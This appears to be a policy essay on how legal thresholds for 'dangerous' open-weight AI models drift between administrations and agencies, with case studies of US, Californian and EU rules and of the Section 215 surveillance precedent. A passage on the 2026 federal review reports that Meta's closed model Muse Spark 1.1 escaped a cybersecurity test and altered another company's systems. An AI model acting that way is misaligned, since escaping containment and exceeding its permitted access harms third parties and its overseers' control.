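The procedures described so far protect the lawmakers who passed the law, but those lawmakers will not be in power forever. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle made this point in a 1989 reply to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast. They called attention to coalitional drift, a change in policy that follows when different lawmakers or a different president takes power. Shepsle developed the point in a 1992 article, *Bureaucratic Drift, Coalitional Drift, and Time Consistency*. If Congress makes an agency easy to watch and steer, the next Congress inherits the same means of steering it. Making the agency independent makes it harder for later lawmakers to interfere, but also harder for the original lawmakers to keep it faithful to their bargain.

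The compute example shows how quickly coalitional drift can happen. Suppose a new president wants the threshold at 10^25.4, and the House and Senate stay the same. To change the law, the president would need the Senate, which would not go below 10^25.6. But the president can appoint an agency head who sets the threshold at 10^25.4, and the House would stop the Senate from reversing it. One election would then have cut the threshold to a quarter of the original figure, without a new law or any disobedience by the agency. An independent agency might have resisted this president, but it might equally have chosen 10^25.2 by itself some years earlier.

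Supporters of open models therefore have to decide whom they trust less, the agency's staff or the winners of future elections, though Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that careful design can reduce both kinds of drift. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011) describes one such design, an agency that regulates a single industry and so tends to hear that industry's views whoever is in power. By this reasoning, a body that dealt mainly with software developers would lean towards release under several presidents, and one that dealt mainly with biodefence would lean the other way. Such a design makes policy more predictable by favouring one side, so it would reassure only that side.

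Politicians seem to plan for losing power. Gersen reports Craig Volden's finding that American state legislators set up more insulated boards when they were less certain of the political future. *Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009) used American trade laws from 1890 to 1990 to argue that legislators consider who is likely to control Congress and the White House next when they decide how much freedom to give an agency. These studies are better evidence that politicians fear coalitional drift than that insulating agencies prevents it.

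Levinson (2011) explains in the *Harvard Law Review* that handing a decision to another body protects a policy only if that body continues to support the policy and keeps its power for longer than the politicians who created it. Theorists have often assumed the second condition without explaining why opponents who win office would leave the body alone. In 1801, for example, the outgoing Federalists tried to protect their influence by filling the American courts with their supporters, but Thomas Jefferson's Republicans took over Congress, repealed the law behind the plan and began impeaching Federalist judges. Levinson also describes forces that help institutions last, including the effort people have put into learning to work within them. A new AI agency would have few such defences in its early years. Even established independent agencies now face greater White House review, which AEI's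 *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* warns could tie their decisions more closely to changing political priorities.

### Why temporary winners build rigid agencies

Terry Moe's 1989 essay *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (notes and quotations in Wikisum's *Moe*) describes how political winners design an agency when they expect to lose the next fight. They want the agency to survive their defeat, so they write detailed mandates, keep political appointees to a minimum, and prefer court-like procedures that outsiders find hard to influence. They accept designs that they would reject if they cared only about how well the agency worked.

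The losers usually have enough votes to demand concessions. Moe thought they would use this leverage to weaken the agency by asking for rights of appeal, opportunities for delay, and "objective" assessments of what each decision would cost. Presidents then add their own controls. Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

An AI law could easily go this way. Safety advocates who won a narrow majority after an attack would have good reason to write a low threshold into the statute and make it hard to change, because they would expect public alarm to fade. Supporters of open models would ask for appeals and a high standard of proof. Developers could plan around the resulting agency to some extent, but it might be poor at telling dangerous models from harmless ones, the one task the promise depends on. Moe also thought that the choices made when an agency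 is founded usually last longer and matter more than later ones. If so, the political mood in the month Congress acts could shape how open models are treated for decades.

This theory is easy to apply too broadly. Some requests from each side are sensible. A right of appeal can correct mistakes, and professional staff may know more than political appointees. We therefore cannot tell from a design feature alone whether its sponsors wanted to improve decisions or obstruct them.

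### How "dangerous" can change without an amendment

When a capability threshold moves, often not everyone can see it, though the argument so far assumes they can. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every situation, so somebody has to fill the gaps later. A law about "dangerous" models is incomplete in this sense because legislators cannot list every future ability or settle in advance how much help to an attacker is too much.

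A law might restrict open models that give "real help" in making a biological weapon. In an imaginary trial of one model, beginners complete 20 per cent of a set of harmless but related laboratory tasks using only the internet, and 26 per cent when they can also use the model. The first head of the agency thinks help is real only if it doubles the success rate, and allows the release. The second thinks any reliable improvement counts, and restricts the same developer's next model, which gets the same result. Both can defend their reading of the law.

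A third head might compare the new model with open models already available. If the best of them already brings beginners up to 25 per cent, the new one adds only one point, and its developer may publish it. This reading loosens the standard with every release, including releases by foreign companies that the agency does not regulate. A series of small steps could eventually give everyone a serious capability, even if no single model gave "real help".

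American agencies have reinterpreted their statutes both to claim power and to disclaim it. Gersen recounts that the Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no authority over tobacco, then decided that it did. The EPA insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases. The Supreme Court ruled against both agencies, narrowing the FDA's powers and widening the EPA's. Gersen uses these cases to question the common belief that agencies always seek more power, and finds only mixed evidence for it in the wider research. Future reinterpretations will therefore not necessarily go against supporters of open models.

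They do have reason to worry about how an agency might reinterpret a rule. In the United States, an agency making a new binding rule must normally give notice and take comments, but it can skip this when it merely interprets an existing rule or announces its general policy. Gersen describes the distinction as notoriously hard to draw. An agency that wanted to tighten the meaning of "real help" might therefore do so in a guidance document, without the notice and comment that Congress had relied on to warn developers.

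A law's effect can also change without anyone reinterpreting it, because the world around it changes. Political scientists sometimes call this drift as well. Callander and Krehbiel conclude that political institutions could in principle cancel it out completely but will rarely do so, since the legislators who control the agenda can demand something in return for updating the law. Supporters of open models could face such a demand when they need a compute threshold raised, as could safety advocates who need it lowered.

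### The Center for AI Policy

*Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023) announced a new advocacy group in Washington on 28 August 2023. The group's first executive director, Thomas Larsen, had been a technical AI safety researcher. The group wanted to give the US government a "stop button for AI" through a federal authority that would monitor hardware and license advanced models. It also wanted strict liability for severe harms.

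The group's early definition of an advanced model covered any model that scored 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, or was trained on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text), or that passed a threshold for number of parameters or training cost. Larsen explained in the comments on the announcement that the group chose 70 per cent because Meta's Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9 per cent. He saw little point in regulating anything weaker, because people could use Llama 2 instead, but thought it plausible that somebody could build a stronger model into something dangerous. He wrote that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, and that the group had deliberately set the threshold well below the level at which one could.

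Many comments on the Center for AI Policy (2023) announcement were hostile. The group had said its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Critics replied that nearly every recent open language model had been trained on at least a trillion tokens, and that dozens of adapted versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70 per cent. One found 3,276 models on Hugging Face by searching for "Llama-2". Another predicted that an agency with so many harmless models to review would either become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish or approve everything without checking.

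Larsen replied in a comment labelled as personal opinion, saying that existing open models would be exempt, the trillion-token criterion had been removed, and clearly harmless models would have a fast route to exemption. The thresholds were unfinished and would probably be "revised significantly throughout this process". Larsen also thought it dangerous to open-source models at the current frontier and wanted to "prevent future extensions of the bar".

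In context, those last words mean nearly the opposite of a promise not to extend the regulation, though a hurried reader could take them as one. The same comment says that the group wanted to avoid pushing forward the frontier of open-source AI. The "bar" was the ability of the best open model, and in another comment Larsen was reluctant to give up the government's power to stop it from rising. This position was candid, and much more restrictive than the one Amodei took in 2026. Both positions could be described as restricting only dangerous models, because they differ over which models are dangerous.

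The changes Larsen announced all favoured open developers, so they don't show that advocates only ever tighten their proposals. But the comment also distinguished the models the authority could control from those it would restrict. The staff who granted exemptions would have decided which open models people could publish. Open models were bound to pass 70 per cent on MMLU in large numbers, and unless somebody amended the definition, nearly all of them would then have depended on those staff.

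Other commenters asked for thresholds that would change automatically, but they disagreed about the direction. One suggested halving a compute threshold every year, because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Another proposed setting the threshold at a percentage of the best current performance, so that it would rise as the technology improved. Both aims were reasonable, but a developer planning a model for 2028 would have needed to know which proposal Congress would adopt.

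Congress enacted neither version. The group went on to draft model legislation, and by 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, its legislative director at the launch, had replaced Larsen as leader. Green-Lowe appealed for donations that year, warning that the organisation would close within 30 days because its traditional donors had declined to fund it. The appeal failed, and barely two years after Larsen had told open developers what to expect, no one was left at the Center to stand by that answer. In the Center's last normal week of work, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*, a staff member finished estimating what the model legislation would cost government and business. A post-mortem published that September, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, attributes the closure to hiring mistakes and to funders who set too high a standard for advocacy and preferred research.

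## How have the thresholds for AI models moved since 2023?

The Center for AI Policy never got its thresholds into law, but between October 2023 and December 2026, the United States, California and the European Union adopted five others, and the US federal government scrapped two of them. Three of the five used the same figure, 10^26 training operations. Every change came from creating or abolishing a whole rule rather than adjusting a number. The table also includes the main proposals that failed or are still pending.

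| Date | Threshold | Who could change it | What happened, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order: companies report on models above 10^26 operations | The Commerce Department, or any president | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 as a barrier to innovation |
| July 2024 | Federal advice on open weights: monitor them, with no threshold | Any later administration could ignore the advice | Officials found too little evidence to justify restrictions |
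| August 2024 | EU AI Act: presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | The duties began in August 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047: safety duties above 10^26 and $100 million in training costs | A state agency from 2027, for the compute figure only | Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it ignored smaller models |
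| January 2025 | US export rule: licences for sending closed weights abroad, above 10^26 | The Commerce Department | A new administration dropped it in May 2025, citing innovation and relations with allies |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53: transparency duties above 10^26 | The state legislature | In force since January 2026 |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version: 10^26, plus tests of revenue and spending | A Commerce official, upwards only | One of its sponsors has since revised it |
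| August 2026 | Voluntary federal review of closed US models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities | The White House | It followed alarm about one Anthropic model; US open-weight models are reportedly exempt |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI and MONITOR bills: testing or approval before release | Largely the Commerce Department | Neither is law |

### The Biden order and the advice on open weights

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 told companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their security measures, say who held the weights and hand over the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order did not bar anyone from publishing a model above either threshold. The main threshold was higher than the models of the day reached.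 Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

These numbers were meant to be temporary. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date, and it did not limit how far or in which direction the secretary could move them. Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, still using 10^26, but never finalized them.

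Biden had also asked for advice on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, replied in July 2024 that the government should not restrict them for the time being. It should collect evidence about the risks, judge that evidence against agreed indicators, and be ready to restrict weights if the findings justified it. NTIA thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

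This was the most careful official version of the promise, because NTIA specified what would have to happen before the policy changed. But it depended on later officials doing the monitoring and agreeing on what it showed, and NTIA could not guarantee either.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, as the Republican platform had promised six months earlier. This ended the 10^26-operation threshold after less than fifteen months. Three days later, Trump signed another order that described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. The new administration did not have to show that models above the threshold were safe, and it did not base the revocation on any such finding.

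### The export rule of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration added another threshold. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion dealt mostly with chips, but it also required many exporters to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so the control would have loosened whenever somebody released a stronger open model.

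Commerce reasoned that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the moment. Khawam's argument that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints also supports the exemption on practical grounds.

Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a lower tier, reasons unrelated to how dangerous the weights were.

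Supporters of open models also lost the exemption for published weights, which ended with the rest of the rule. The loss was small because export law already left most published information unrestricted.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 would have gone further than any federal measure. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. Developers of open models would also have stayed responsible for versions that outsiders had modified for less than $10 million.

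Under the bill, a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027, up or down, but the $100 million training-cost test was written into the statute. If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^25, a model that cost $20 million to train would still have been outside the law. This would have given small open developers some protection against the agency, though not against a later legislature.

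Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and has the same weakness.

The compute threshold stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, but the duties changed substantially. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and developers must report serious incidents, but the law does not forbid any release. Developers of open-weight models therefore faced some extra paperwork instead of a possible ban on publishing.

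SB 53 also gives officials less power over its definitions. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, but only the legislature can change them. Officials still have to apply the law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California does so will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

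Congress could also override California's threshold. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on 4 June 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its three-year preemption clause would have restricted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Both Republicans and Democrats opposed the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Representative Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, calling such preemption a "non-starter".

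### The European presumption

The EU's threshold is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the usual American one. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can contest the presumption for a particular model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable.

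Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It had trained the model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the European threshold but well under half of the American one.

The Act gives open-source developers a limited exemption. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a genuinely free licence can skip some technical documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The documentation exemption ends once a model carries systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that ban commercial use or impose special terms on companies with very large numbers of users, though many people would call such licences open.

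The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. It adopts an amendment, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, then has three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, considering developments such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. A future Commission could cite this requirement to either lower or raise the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, as one of the Center for AI Policy's commenters had pointed out. If the aim is to cover only the frontier, cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because it brings 10^25 within reach of many ordinary companies.

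The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would come too late for weights already published.

### The federal review of 2026

The next US threshold came from President Trump, who had abolished an earlier one. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, the process began in April 2026 with the announcement that Mythos, a new Anthropic model, posed serious cyber dangers. Trump signed an executive order at the start of June, and the White House showed the leading companies its framework for testing models on 4 August.

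The review is voluntary and, according to press reports, exempts open-weight models made by American companies. The fullest description is Xinhua's (新华网) summary of American coverage, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Developers are to submit closed American models that show state-of-the-art cyber abilities on benchmarks, and the order allows the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

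Outsiders could not check the framework's wording because the White House had not published it. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported at the time that the White House had no plans to do so, and the framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September. Its scope is also uncertain. Hess describes an exemption for American models, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that the exemption seems to cover Chinese models too.

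The exemption may protect open models mainly when they would fall outside the review anyway. The Center for American Progress describes the covered models as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If officials apply that literally, the threshold rises with every advance at the frontier, and a model that trails the leaders is outside the review whether or not its weights are open. The best open models were still some months behind in cyber capabilities, so most open models would not have needed the exemption. It would start to matter when an American open-weight model caught up, but Xinhua reports that open models which are exempt at first may face review if their capabilities later increase sharply.

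MacCarthy thinks the exemption is a mistake and attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a cybersecurity test through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test the closed model rigorously but exempt the open one because of a business decision about its weights.

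That is hard to answer if the purpose of the review is to find dangerous abilities. But MacCarthy also wants to ban open models that fail the tests, with hosting sites and cloud companies enforcing the ban, while calling a general ban on open models "a terrible idea". This is the same promise with enforcement added. Banning the models that fail would hinder casual attackers far more than a capable group that already had a copy. MacCarthy accepts that the law cannot easily reach companies and servers abroad, and proposes cooperating with China on this problem.

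The campaign had started as a defence against much harsher restrictions. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models. A year later, with no election in between, MacCarthy reports that some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. Rivalry with China was at least as strong a motive as any measured danger. Such restrictions could have covered a harmless model because its developer was based in China, so a precise definition of "dangerous" would not have protected it.

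The administration's demands on developers had grown by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that a proposed system of compulsory approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. It is unclear whether any of this applies to open-weight developers, but if it does, the August exemption has already shrunk.

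### How the bills of 2026 treat open release

Thresholds can also change before a bill becomes law. The June draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue. Seven weeks later, some of the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which lowered the revenue test to $50 million over three years and added a requirement that the developer had spent $1 billion on AI over the same period. The new definition would include a start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI, but exclude a company that had earned $700 million and spent $300 million.

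The compute threshold in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was the familiar 10^26. A Commerce Department official could raise this threshold and the company thresholds, but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the official's rule-making authority as "narrow", but the July text left the official other important decisions. Releasing a model's weights could count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the official would write the criteria for when it did.

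The bill's definitions would also have caused arguments. The bill counted help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help was "not publicly available". It separately excluded information that people could already get from a source "other than a foundation model". Suppose one open model already explains a step in making a toxin, and a second developer wants to publish a model that explains it equally well. The developer could say the help is publicly available, because anyone can download the first model. The official could reply that another AI model does not count as a source. Each could cite part of the bill, and if the developer's reading prevailed, every open release would make the next one easier to justify.

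For the largest developers, assessors would have asked whether a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This question is very close to the "more harm than good" test that caused trouble in the developer's example. The text does not settle whether benefits the public already gets from earlier models should count in the new model's favour.

A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal gave officials less power to change which AI systems it covered. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The bill was also stricter about open release, which it treated as deployment and prohibited unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme.

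Members of Congress had proposed three stronger bills by early December 2026. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later. The third is a revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the July version, has not formally joined it.

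SAFE AI, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, they differ mainly in who does the testing and how much the government prescribes. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. MONITOR would require developers to get approval, based on testing by independent organisations, before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but without binding federal safety standards.

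A power to block releases affects open-weight developers more than others, because they cannot get approval by adding a filter or choosing their customers. The standard for blocking therefore matters as much to them as the compute threshold, and it varies between proposals. For example, Anthropic's leaked draft would allow blocking only for an imminent risk of catastrophe, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

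Under SAFE AI, officials could tighten the rules considerably without changing a compute threshold. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grew. A model could then be restricted for improving too much on the last one, even if its abilities were acceptable in themselves. Rep. Sara Jacobs presents this flexibility as a strength. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she calls the bill "built to adapt as the technology changes" and "a floor – not a ceiling", which leaves states free to be stricter.

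Safety advocates who fear a fixed threshold should like that, though Hashim and colleagues complain that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. Supporters of open models have more to worry about. The leading federal draft in June would have blocked state rules on model development for three years, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore comply with federal law and still face a lower threshold in California or New York.

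### Counting the changes

The rules have changed seven times since 2023, counting adoptions and repeals separately and excluding bills that did not become law. Five changes tightened the rules: Biden's order, the AI Act, the export rule, SB 53 and the 2026 review. The revocation of Biden's order and the withdrawal of the export rule loosened them. The NTIA report and the SB 1047 veto left the law as it was, though counting the veto as a loosening would bring the number of loosenings to three.

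Only one of the seven, the 2026 review, clearly followed evidence about what a particular model could do. That evidence explains the review better than it explains the exemption, which MacCarthy attributes partly to lobbying. A generous count might add SB 53, because Newsom commissioned an expert report before signing it, but that report covered how to govern frontier models in general. Biden's order and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took shape in the year after ChatGPT appeared and were based mostly on what future models might do. It is reasonable to guard against a danger before it arrives, but doing so meant that nobody could use a measurement to show that 10^26 was the right threshold.

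Both loosenings came within four months of a change of president, and neither was based on evidence that the danger had fallen. This fits coalitional drift in the direction safety advocates fear.

Supporters of open models have less evidence for their own fear so far. None of the seven changes banned the publication of open weights, and two of the five new thresholds included exemptions for them. But during these years the best open models trailed the best closed ones, and NTIA could still say that the evidence of danger was thin, so officials had little reason to break the promise. The talk of restricting Chinese models in 2026 suggests that they might quickly find a reason.

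The count also misses a loosening that nobody voted for. The threshold was 10^26 operations in October 2023 and again in the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, but in the meantime developers learned to do more with the same computation. If the computation needed for a given result halves every year, which is a cautious assumption, a developer in July 2026 could match a 10^26 model of October 2023 with about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A model with the level of ability that the threshold was meant to cover in 2023 would then fall well below it, and restoring the original standard would mean dividing the threshold by more than six. Safety advocates could accurately describe that cut as maintenance, although it would still move the threshold for a developer who had planned around 10^26.

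The legal form of the thresholds seems to have mattered too. The two that disappeared were executive measures, which a new administration could drop without Congress. The AI Act and SB 53 are statutes, and both are still in force. But SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, and California has had the same governor throughout, so its threshold and definitions have not yet been through a change of power.

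## What happened to similar thresholds in other fields?

The AI thresholds still in force are too new to show what a second or third set of officials will do with them. Four American restrictions from other fields have had longer to change: a surveillance law, export controls on computer chips, export controls on encryption, and safety rules for genetic engineering. Officials extended their reach under the surveillance law and the chip controls, at least at first, but relaxed the restrictions on encryption and genetic engineering.

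### Section 215 and the word "relevant"

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask a secret court to order a business to hand over records. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) explains that the FBI could previously seek records from only four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let it seek "any tangible things" from anyone if it wanted them for an investigation into foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage.

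Jim Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wrote the version of the Act that passed. He thought the Justice Department's first draft gave the government too much power, and he insisted that Section 215 expire unless Congress renewed it. In March 2006 Congress also tightened the wording to require the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". A "threat assessment", an inquiry that agents can open without any particular facts, did not count.

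Eleven weeks later, the new word became the legal basis for collecting the telephone records of most Americans. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been gathering these records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. They showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. On 24 May 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the same collection under Section 215. The *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reconstructs this history. Howard's ten-page order recited the findings the statute required and set rules for using the records, but no opinion accompanied it to explain why everybody's calls were relevant. The court first explained its reasoning in an opinion of 29 August 2013, after the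 former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked one of its orders. That opinion became public in September.

The Department of Justice (2013) set out the government's argument in a letter to Sensenbrenner. Analysts wanted to start from a suspect's number and trace its contacts, including contacts from years before, but they could not know in advance which records would matter. Telephone companies might delete old records, and nobody could trace a chain of calls across several companies without combining their records. The department argued that the whole collection was relevant because the NSA needed all of it to find the small part connected with terrorism. It added that the court allowed searches only on numbers with a suspected link to terrorism, and that analysts had used fewer than 300 such numbers in 2012.

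Ordinary courts had accepted smaller versions of this reasoning. One upheld a subpoena for records of every money order above $1,000 from a Western Union agent in Kansas City over more than two years, although most of the customers were presumably innocent. A federal district judge accepted the government's reading of Section 215 in December 2013. So an official could have held that interpretation in good faith.

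### The protest of the law's author

Sensenbrenner wrote to the attorney general the day after the leak became public. He complained that in March 2011 a Justice Department official had told his committee that the government used Section 215 for things like hotel and car rental records, and obtained fewer than 40 orders a year. Bennett (2013), in *Sensenbrenner on DOJ Testimony Regarding Section 215*, pointed out that the letter left out a sentence in which the official said some orders supported "highly sensitive intelligence collection operations" on which the committee had received separate briefings. So Sensenbrenner had been given a hint, but the number of orders was a poor guide to the number of people affected, since a single order could cover every customer of a telephone company.

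In *Motion for Leave to File Brief Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Sensenbrenner (2013) conceded that "relevance" usually has a broad meaning and that Congress had known this. He maintained that it was still a limit, and that Congress had meant it to require a link between the records and a specific investigation. He told the national broadcaster NPR that the standard "was intended to limit what NSA could do", but that the agency treated it as an expansion (Alabama Public Radio, 2013).

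Sensenbrenner had far more power over Section 215 than any AI safety advocate is likely to have over a future threshold. He wrote the law, sat on a committee that oversaw it, and voted on its renewals. Yet he told the court that he had voted to renew the section without knowing the programme's full scope, and would not have done so if he had known. The Justice Department replied that it had supplied a classified paper for members to read before the votes. But in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not share that paper with other representatives.

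The limits inside the programme also failed. Howard's order let analysts search the records only for numbers that met the court's standard of suspicion. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that an NSA system had been automatically checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 met the standard. The NSA said it had thought the restriction covered only "archived" data, and the system scanned records before they reached the archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", but he let the collection continue, largely because the government kept telling the court that it was vital to national security.

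Five years later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined that assurance with access to classified files. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board saw no bad faith, and blamed the breaches of the court's rules on the programme's size and complexity. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI threshold that depends on classified tests, because outsiders could not check whether the programme was worth having, even though judges reviewed it about every ninety days.

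### The ruling, the reform and the lapse

On 7 May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the federal Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The court accepted that relevance is a generous standard, but reasoned that a record must be relevant to something in particular. The government had named no specific investigation to which everybody's calls were relevant. It was in effect treating all counterterrorism as one enormous investigation, which made the words "authorized investigation" meaningless. This also defeated the purpose of excluding threat assessments, because the NSA was collecting records with even less reason to look at them than a threat assessment would require. The same logic would have allowed the government to collect everyone's financial records, medical records and emails.

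As a fallback, the government argued that Congress had approved this reading by renewing the section in 2010 and 2011. The judges refused to infer approval of an interpretation that the public and many members of Congress had never seen. They suggested that the surveillance court had reached a different answer partly because it had heard only the government's side.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit declined to order an immediate halt to the programme, because Section 215 was about to expire and Congress was already debating a replacement. The section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a day later. The act required the FBI to base each request on a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. A state, a postal code or the name of a telephone company was too broad. According to the House report, quoted on the blog emptywheel, the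 aim was to "restore meaningful limits" to the relevance requirement. But as the ACLU recounts, the government persuaded the surveillance court to let bulk collection restart for a 180-day transition.

The new law still let the government collect the call records of people who had been in contact with the person it named. In Liu's example, if Alice called Bob and Bob called Charles, an order naming Alice's number could produce the records of both calls. But Congress had now debated this power openly, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found that the statute did authorise the replacement programme. The programme still worked badly, and in 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because telephone companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive.

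Section 215 expired again on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal four days earlier and the Senate passed a different version in May, but the two chambers never agreed on a common text. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired, though the expanded powers remained available for investigations that had begun before the deadline. Similarly, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Section 702, a surveillance power that covers communications with people abroad, expired in June 2026, but that existing court orders allow collection until March 2027.

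The expiry date worked best of the protections that Sensenbrenner wrote or relied on. The word "relevant" failed as a protection for nine years, and so did testimony to Congress. The expiry date forced Congress to vote, but members renewed the section seven times before they held a vote knowing what they were voting on. That vote came about only because of a leak, which legislators cannot provide for in a statute.

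### Chips built to fit under the threshold

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, using a numerical threshold to define which chips were covered. Biden administration officials called this approach a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The promise about open models is similar, with "dangerous" in place of "critical".

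A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 also barely met.

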